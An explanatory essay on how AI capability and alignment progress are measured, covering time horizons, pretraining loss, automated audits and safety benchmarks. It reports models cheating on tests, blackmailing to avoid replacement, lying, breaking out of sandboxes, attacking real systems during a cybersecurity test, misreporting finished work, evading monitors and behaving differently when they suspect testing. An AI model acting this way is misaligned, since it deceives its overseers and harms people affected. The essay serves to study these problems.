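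### Tasks measured in hours

METR measures capability in human working time, a unit that people outside the field can understand. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR calculates a model's time horizon. Most of METR's tasks involve software. For each task, METR records how long human experts need and how often the model succeeds in about eight attempts. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The curve has the same shape as the one used for the Epoch index, but METR gets the difficulty of each task by timing people, while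 Epoch infers the difficulty of each benchmark from the models' scores.

Hours form a ratio scale, so one horizon can be twice another. In the METR results that Epoch reproduces, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long, but that doesn't make it 26 times as capable, because another measure of capability could give a different ratio. A horizon also measures performance only on METR's collection of tasks, and a different collection could give the same model a different horizon.

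Epoch also searched these horizons for a change of pace and found that their logarithm began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024. At that rate, a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every five. The 40 percent lies inside the range that Epoch gives for the index, so both measures may reflect the same event. But the estimates of how much faster capabilities research became in 2024 still differ, at 40 percent for the horizons and 85 percent for the index, and they date the change six months apart.

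By 2026 the best models had exceeded the range that METR's tasks could reliably measure. METR states on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. If a model completes most of them, METR can tell that it has passed 16 hours but has little basis for estimating by how much, so scores for the best models are closer to a ranking than a measurement in hours.

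The estimates were already imprecise before any model reached the limit. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20.4 hours.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. According to Research & Development World, the horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

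The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, almost as large a ratio as the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably gives too low a figure, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives too high a figure, because the model might not have been able to do the task honestly. Cheating is also an alignment failure, so measuring this model's capability required first deciding how to treat its misalignment.

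### Predicting text

The oldest of these measures is perplexity, which does not involve tasks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Perplexity measures how well the resulting model predicts text it was not trained on. Lower perplexity is better, and its logarithm is the loss.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss. At each position in the test text, we take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of these values. If a model gave probabilities of 50 percent and 25 percent to the two correct tokens in a two-token test, its loss would be about 1.04, the average of 0.69 and 1.39.

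In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could share. Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from one process, training a better predictor, so tracking that process should reveal more about progress than any list of skills would. Pachocki also wants the measure to inform safety limits that companies would adopt together.

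OpenAI published its own record at the same time. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, where that probability would be about 50 percent.

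These small drops in perplexity have very large consequences, and their size does not show what a model will be able to do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Still, perplexity has one clear advantage over benchmark scores, which *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes as noisier.

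The loss data put the acceleration at another date, February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until that month and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

| Measure | When the pace changed | New pace relative to old |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | 1.85 times |
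| METR time horizon (logarithm) | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

The last ratio is so high partly because the earlier pace was so low. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. On Epoch's index they are 27 points apart. Someone comparing alignment with capabilities over those years could therefore find that capabilities advanced quickly or hardly at all, depending on the measure. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but a single straight line still describes Epoch's frontier from September 2024 to June 2026.

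One explanation for the sudden fall is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a steep drop without any lasting change in the speed of research. gw argues that METR should have treated this as the default explanation, but doesn't claim to know that it happened.

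The flat stretch may be partly an artifact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph does not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict individually, so the average loss per token can stay level while a model gets better at predicting the text as a whole.

The choice of test text also matters. OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, and recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss might fall faster there than on other text. Patel and Han did not use loss to compare models trained on different data. In their small-scale experiments, better data raised efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better model designs and training methods raised it 3.7-fold. If the same holds at the frontier, loss on a fixed text is least reliable for measuring the largest source of progress, better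 data.

### What perplexity leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and publishes Anthropic's own curve. But the loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs. Much of the recent progress on mathematics and programming comes from that stage.

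Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The index here is Anthropic's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by as much as 22 points on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index, so the two measures rank the models differently. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

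Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the loss by changing the training mix or the test format, and that a limit on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The two companies' losses cannot be compared directly because each company uses its own code as the test text. Kaplan thinks the slopes can be compared, but this assumes a given fall in loss represents about the same improvement on both sets of code, which nobody has shown.

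In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity misses in open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. For 19 reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, Ivanov measured the loss of the underlying pretrained model, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's Epoch score from that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. This is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year by which the open-weight frontier rose, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent.

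Ivanov got much the same result when measuring loss on code, web text or other material, which weakens the objection to OpenAI's use of code. The formula also accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores. But the release date stands in for everything other than loss that changed over those 18 months, possibly including more training on questions like those in benchmarks. Ivanov is far from certain that the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a company could hold its models' perplexity constant and still advance on the index at about half the usual speed.

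## Alignment scores across successive models

Companies also track alignment from one model to the next, usually by reporting a misalignment score, which is the rate or severity of a model's unwanted behavior on a given test. Many of these scores fell steeply between mid-2025 and late 2026. Over the same period, the companies changed their tests and the models became more likely to suspect they were being tested.

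### How an automated audit works

The most comprehensive scores come from automated auditing, which starts with a scenario written by a researcher. *Alignment is not solved* gives two examples: a shopping assistant for the dark web, and an imminent shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people.

An auditing model then acts out the scenario with the target, which is the model under test. In the shutdown scenario, it might write an email from an engineer who plans to switch the target off, and show it to the target. It adjusts the situation over many turns, trying to get the target to misbehave. A third model, the judge, reads the finished transcript and rates it on qualities such as deception or cooperation with misuse. Researchers average the ratings over all the scenarios.

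Anthropic ran about 2,300 sessions and used about 30 measures to audit Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card (the report on testing that a company publishes with a new model). A companion summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, reports an average misaligned-behavior score of about 1.4 for the model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 1 is best.

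Very different models can have the same average score of 1.4. A judge's scores for twenty transcripts average 1.4 if twelve are 1 and eight are 2, but also if nineteen are 1 and one is 9. The first model often has trivial faults, while the second has a single severe one. The average also can't fall much further, because the lowest possible score is 1.

### A reversal during 2025

In a January 2026 post, Leike describes alignment problems that got worse before they got better. As companies expanded reinforcement learning, several models began to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on tests meant to check its code, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Most models of that generation would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates, though Anthropic corrected most of this before release. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it.

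The audit scores then improved over six months. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025. Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned by this measure, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5.

Leike credits simple interventions for reducing blackmail and similar behavior in Anthropic's models. Anthropic prepared example answers, prompts for reinforcement learning, and artificial data for the models that assign rewards. The rate of such behavior fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there in later models.

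Models' behavior improved rapidly, but this doesn't show that research progressed equally rapidly. Matuschak explained the earlier good behavior in a similar way, saying that companies had not tried very hard until recently. Leike would presumably reply that learning how well simple methods work is an important finding. A few months earlier, he had not been confident that they would work well.

### The series in 2026

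Anthropic's scores improved in 2026, but not with every release. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6, released in February, on essentially every safety measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model did better on misaligned behavior than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5, which was released five weeks earlier. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the best audit scores of any model so far.

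A plot of these models by date will therefore show a setback at the start of September, but plotting Mythos, the more capable line, separately from Opus will show both lines improving.

Two narrower tests show much larger changes. The first covers destructive actions in live computer systems, and its figures come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card. For the second, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, and counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported the second test's results in November 2026, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

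| Test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Opus 4.5: 25.0%; Opus 4.6: 8.2%; Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
| Reaching outside the sandbox | Mythos 5: 39%; Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

Nearly all the improvement on the sandbox test came between Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5.5 in September. The last two models differ by only 0.2 percentage points, or one scenario in 500.

The two rows cannot be joined into one trend because they come from different tests. Reckless behavior had almost disappeared with Mythos Preview on the first test, but Mythos 5, the next model in the same line, was reckless in more than a third of scenarios on the second. Mythos 5 may be more reckless than Mythos Preview, or the second test may have exposed a weakness that the first could not.

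When companies build tests around failures they have just seen, each test is likely to show fast progress, even if new kinds of failure keep appearing at the same rate. The first score is bad because the failure prompted the test, and the score improves once the company trains against that failure.

The main audit has also changed. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that it had roughly 2,000 scenarios by Opus 5.5. Anthropic had broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents. A score of 1.4 from one version of the audit therefore can't be compared with a 1.4 from another. Comparisons are safer when Anthropic runs several models through the same version, as it did when Opus 5.5 beat recent Claude models on nearly every measure.

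Even then, other tests of the same model may give conflicting results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, when the model worked as an agent without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In long conversations, it became safer on biological weapons but less safe on surveillance and influence operations. Refusing harmful requests is partly a matter of misuse rather than alignment, but Anthropic's audit also rates cooperation with misuse.

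Outside testers have found smaller differences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave five models the same cybersecurity tasks, 475 runs each, and counted how often they used forbidden shortcuts. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates as 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 percent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. With this many runs, chance alone could produce the differences among OpenAI's three models, so they show no clear trend. When AISI asked the models afterwards about what they had done, they said it was wrong less than half the time.

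Better alignment scores have not led Anthropic to lower its risk estimates. It rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for any earlier model, even though the audit scores had improved. With Mythos 5.1 it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and the company may also trust its tests less than it did.

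### One test for 24 models

Giving old and new models the same test avoids the problem of changing tests. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) gave 904 scenarios to 24 models from nine companies. The scenarios cover 37 behaviors in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, scheming and corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction or shutdown).

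In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims to have experience with a startup accelerator. The target passes if it stands by its criticism despite the claimed authority. Many scenarios become harder only if the target first shows some weakness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and a score of 4 or higher counted as a pass.

| Company | Older model | Newer model |
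|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 79.9% passed | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 90.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 64.0% | GPT-5.2: 87.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 62.4% | Gemini 3 Pro: 70.9% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B: 54.9% | Llama 4 Maverick: 57.4% |

These results broadly support Leike's account. The failure rate fell by half, from 20.1 percent for Sonnet 4 to 10.0 percent for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 came close to Anthropic's best models, but it is much newer than GPT-4o, so the size of that gain is weak evidence of how fast OpenAI's models improved. Google's gain was smaller. The study does not reproduce the last step in Leike's series, because Opus 4.5 passed 89.9 percent of scenarios, almost the same share as Sonnet 4.5.

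The evidence is not fully independent of Anthropic's methods. The scenarios come partly from Petri, an auditing tool that works much like Anthropic's audit. The judge was also a Claude model, and Claude models ranked highest. Petrova and Burden checked for favoritism and found it negligible.

They also had five people rate each of 50 conversations, and the average human scores correlated strongly with the judge's (r = 0.84). The two scores were within one point on 84 percent of the conversations, but the people and the judge seldom agreed on which specific failures had occurred. That matters little for ranking models, but a developer who wants to fix a model needs to know what it did wrong. In a separate check, people gave 100 of the scenarios an average of 4.10 out of 5 for realism. Plausibility scored lowest of the five qualities they rated, at 3.86.

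In the study, models that did well on one behavior usually did well on the others, which bears on whether alignment is one property or many. Of the correlations between behaviors, 95.3 percent were positive. A single statistical factor explained 60.2 percent of the variation in scores, and the next largest explained 7.8 percent. Petrova and Burden compare this factor to the *g* factor in psychology, the general ability that seems to underlie people's scores on different mental tests.

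Self-preservation was the only one of the 37 behaviors that correlated negatively with the general factor, at −0.113. The paper suggests that this reflects a real tension, since a useful agent has to persist with its goals but also accept being stopped. With only 24 models, though, a correlation that small is hard to distinguish from zero, so it is safer to conclude that the general factor is almost no use for predicting self-preservation.

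If the factor is real, one alignment score per model is a reasonable summary, and training for one good behavior may improve others. But the same pattern would appear if careful companies trained their models for each behavior separately and careless companies trained for none. The factor also overlaps with general capability, which could explain some of the improvement in the table. A good overall score can also hide a weakness. Robustness to attack was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.03 on it but 4.88 on safety.

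### Performance gap recovered

Behavior scores do not measure whether researchers are learning to supervise models more capable than themselves. Researchers can study this by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They want the stronger model to use its existing knowledge instead of copying the weak model's mistakes.

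A team at OpenAI that included Leike introduced a measure for these experiments in 2023, called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak supervisor's score on the task, S is the strong model's score after training on the weak supervisor's labels, and C is the ceiling, the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60 percent of answers right, the strong model gets 81 percent, and the ceiling is 90 percent. The PGR is (81 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 70 percent. A PGR of zero means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100 percent means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

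PGR measures progress in methods produced by research rather than the behavior of any product, but it also depends on capabilities. If a better strong model raises the ceiling from 90 to 95 percent, but training on weak labels still yields 81 percent, the PGR falls from 70 to 60 percent. The method is no worse, but it recovers a smaller share of what the model could do.

Adding the same amount to all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves PGR unchanged, but other changes of scale change it. In the original example, the error rates are 40, 19 and 10 percent, and on a logarithmic scale the strong model has recovered only 54 percent of the gap. Researchers also need the correct answers to calculate the ceiling, so they cannot use PGR on the problems that matter most, where nobody knows the right answer.

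Leike lists PGR as a way to measure several areas of alignment research. But he says his team made little progress on hard, "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answers, despite devoting much of its 2025 research on supervision to them. He isn't sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to improve. Leike thus reports that models behaved much better in 2025, while his team made very little progress on one of the problems he considers central to aligning more powerful models.

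### Less misalignment or less detected misalignment

The main objection to all the behavior scores is that they count only the misalignment a test detects, and a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Barak and his critics disagreed about how much a model's observed behavior can differ from its actual alignment. The best evidence on this comes from studies of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test.

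Evaluation awareness is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This figure does not measure how often the model reached the right conclusion or whether it behaved differently as a result.

Anthropic uses a stricter definition. It examines a model's internal activity during the audit and counts a transcript only if awareness of the test appears to have shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) shows that the share of transcripts counted rose with every release, from 32 percent for Opus 5 to 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2.

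Leike replied to this objection in January. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that one set of training data was causing much of the model's evaluation awareness, and removed that data. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. If awareness had been producing the good scores, reducing it should have made them worse. Leike concluded that awareness had some effect on the scores, but a minor one compared with the improvement in alignment. He did not claim to know whether this was true of other companies' models.

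This is a good argument about Opus 4.5, but other parts of the training may have improved the model enough to hide the effect of removing the data. Anthropic ran a cleaner experiment on Opus 4.6, suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing a test and repeating the audit on the same model. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behavior, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on the rest. Mowshowitz agreed that awareness of being tested was not yet distorting the results much.

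Mythos 5.2 is the most test-aware of these models, but cheema found almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, that awareness changes its behavior. Anthropic's reassurance is therefore best supported for the older models, which were less aware of being tested.

Greater awareness of being tested could improve a model's audit score by itself. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the scenarios where this awareness doesn't affect its choices, and in none where it does. If awareness affects its choices in 32 percent of all scenarios, the audit finds misbehavior in 6.8 percent. If that share rises to 43 percent, the audit finds misbehavior in 5.7 percent. The score improves by about a sixth, although the model is no better aligned.

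Awareness would have to shape the model's choices in at least 92 percent of scenarios to produce the sandbox test's drop from 39 to 3.1 percent in the same way. Anthropic's 43 percent is much too low for that, which suggests that most of the drop was real. But the calculation assumes that suspicion is spread evenly across scenarios. If a model is most suspicious in the scenarios that tempt it most, a lower level of awareness could produce the same drop. And if AISI's 96 percent is closer to the share of cases in which awareness affects behavior, awareness could account for the entire drop.

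Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organizations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. Suspecting a test might make a model more careful in an audit, but here the model used that suspicion as an excuse to attack. The excuse was not always sincere or consistent, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

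Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these investigations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models knowing they were being evaluated. Both organizations had detailed knowledge of the case, but they could not agree on whether a better score meant better alignment.

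Researchers can instead look for misbehavior that nobody staged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set that search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but the larger search could also have missed some, because it still relied on automated filters and on Claude to identify them.

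Finding real misbehavior may also be getting harder. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that in the weakest sandbox, excluding refusals, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused in 64 percent of all its test runs. These results are compatible with Anthropic's 3.1 percent, because AISI tested what a model can do when told to escape, while Anthropic measured what it does without such an instruction. Together they suggest that the model seldom leaves a sandbox on its own initiative but would be harder to catch if it did.

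### Misalignment in ordinary work

The critics also have evidence from everyday use. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's post on current misalignment, found Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 much less aligned than Anthropic's system cards had led him to expect. He attributes the gap partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic fitting its models too closely to its own tests and its staff's experience. He thinks the rest may come from commercial pressure to understate problems or from other biases.

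Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded the models for appearing to succeed, and he sees no coherent plan behind the behavior. When he asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it usually answered at once that it had not. His evidence does not depend on a model pretending to be good during tests. An audit built around blackmail or shutdown could miss the behavior even if the model did not recognize the audit.

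Greenblatt also found that AI reviewers often missed cheating unless he told them to look for it and described the kind involved. Some were persuaded by a misleading write-up even after such a warning. Runs that cheated achieved less but looked better to reviewers, so a high rating could be a surprisingly poor sign of real progress. An AI judge with the same weakness would give good alignment scores to models that had become better at misleading it. Greenblatt suspects that models are improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good, at least where the work is hard to check.

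Greenblatt's observations come mainly from one person's work with two models, and they include some progress, since Opus 4.6 stopped early less often than Opus 4.5. He expected more progress, giving a 70 percent chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks equally close to the limits of what models could then do, and a 45 percent chance that they would virtually disappear. But he thought similar misalignment was very likely to persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree about the answer, as is the case for much alignment research.

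## Whether safety scores measure more than capability

A model can pass a safety test because it behaves better or because it is more capable. In the second case, comparing its safety score with its capability score just compares two measures of capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the first large study of how often this happens. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. The study appeared as a preprint and as a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, with slightly different models and tests. The figures below come from the preprint unless the text names the conference version.

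### Extracting the capabilities component

The team tested open-weight language models on 12 capability benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. They analyzed 27 base models, trained only to predict text, separately from 26 chat models, trained further to act as assistants.

They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating the rest. Next they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model:

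capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. Benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together get larger weights. This weighted sum is the capabilities component, the single factor that explains most of the variation in the scores. It explained 71 percent among chat models and 78 percent among base models. In the conference version, which used 22 chat models, 24 base models and 14 benchmarks, the figures are 71 and 72 percent.

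The weights may not matter much. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a LessWrong forum summary of the study, adamk suspected that a plain average would have given very similar results.

Among chat models, the capabilities score ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Zero is the average of the models in the table, so ratios between these scores are meaningless, as they are for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

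Finally, the team gave the same models a range of safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer. For each benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety and capability rankings. It is 1 if the rankings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark. The team called any correlation below 0.4 low.

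### What rose with capability

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. These are the main results for chat models.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Recognizing what is ethical (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Questions used in research on supervising stronger models (GPQA, QuALITY) | 0.78, 0.89 |
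| Older tests of robustness to tricky text (ANLI, AdvGLUE) | 0.82, 0.66 |
| Social bias (three benchmarks) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three kinds of attack) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Not flattering the user's opinions | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal to help with something harmful. The older robustness tests use fixed sets of altered or misleading text, which mostly don't fool more capable models. Jailbreak resistance and performance on the older tests are both called "adversarial robustness", but only scores on the older tests rise with capability.

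Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that tests of moral knowledge follow capability while tests of moral tendencies may not. For example, a model can learn from books that flattery is dishonest and still flatter its users. The researchers warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability. In BBQ, a common bias test, some questions can be answered from the text and others cannot. Accuracy on the answerable questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, but scores on the unanswerable ones had a correlation of −0.37. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the answerable questions as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

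The strongest negative correlations are less alarming than they look. WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model loses points for correct answers. It is therefore a capability test with the scoring reversed, and a correlation of −0.88 is no better evidence about a separate safety property than one of 0.88 would be. WMDP can still be useful for its main purpose, which is judging methods that remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

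The two versions of the study also disagree about MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that test whether models seek power or behave unethically. The preprint gives correlations between −0.53 and −0.46, but the conference version by Ren and colleagues gives 0.46 to 0.55. Both say that a positive number means safer behavior. The correlations are similar in size but opposite in sign, which suggests that one version scored the games backwards, so neither result is good evidence about whether capable models seek power. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is also classified as a safety benchmark in the preprint but as one of the 14 capability benchmarks in the conference paper.

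### A safety score that rises with accuracy

The study's clearest example concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70 percent of the questions where it is 70 percent confident. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, so the team subtracted the Brier score from 1 to get a score that rises with safety.

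For a model that always states confidence c and is right a fraction p of the time, the Brier score has two parts:

Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first part measures miscalibration, and the second depends only on accuracy and shrinks as p rises from one half toward 1. The three successive models in this invented example are all overconfident.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
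| Confidence | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 85% | 87% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 10 points | 12 points |
| Miscalibration part | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| Accuracy part | 0.210 | 0.128 | 0.113 |
| Safety score (1 − Brier score) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

From A to B, the safety score rises by 0.08 only because the model knows more answers. From B to C it rises again, although calibration gets worse. A company could truthfully report improvement on a standard calibration measure in both years.

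In the team's data, the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on the same questions, while a measure of miscalibration alone correlated at 0.20. The Brier score works well for comparing two calibration methods on one model, because the model's accuracy stays about the same, but it is misleading for comparing different models.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar problem in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline score, F1, rises when a model catches unsafe records and falls when it raises false alarms. F1 correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, the academic exam. The share of harmless records that a model correctly identified correlated at only 0.16, although both measures are calculated from the same answers. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get an F1 of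 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

### What a correlation means for comparing rates

Suppose a safety score always equals 50 plus twice a model's capabilities score. If the capabilities score rises by 3 points one year and 5 the next, the safety score rises by 6 and then 10. A graph of the two would show alignment keeping pace with capabilities, even in a year when alignment researchers achieved nothing. Such a score therefore can't be used to measure the rate of alignment progress separately from that of capabilities.

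In practice the correlations are lower than 1, so safety scores contain some information that capability scores don't. With a correlation of 0.8, capability accounts for 64 percent of the variation in the safety ranking. Researchers can ask whether a model is safer than others of the same capability, which is close to what Ren and colleagues call differential safety progress. If a model's capability predicts a safety score of 60 and the model gets 68, the extra 8 points may come from better safety methods, though some of them are likely to be noise.

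When a safety score correlates only weakly with capability, the rates of safety and capability progress have no common unit. A rise in resistance to jailbreaks, for example, may well be real progress in safety, but nothing links it to the capability scale. A low correlation also doesn't show that a test is good, since a test that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero.

When safety falls as capability rises, as with flattery in the 2024 models, we can at least compare the directions without a common unit. But the study compared models with one another and did not track them over time. Although it found that more capable models flattered more, a company could still reduce flattery in its next release.

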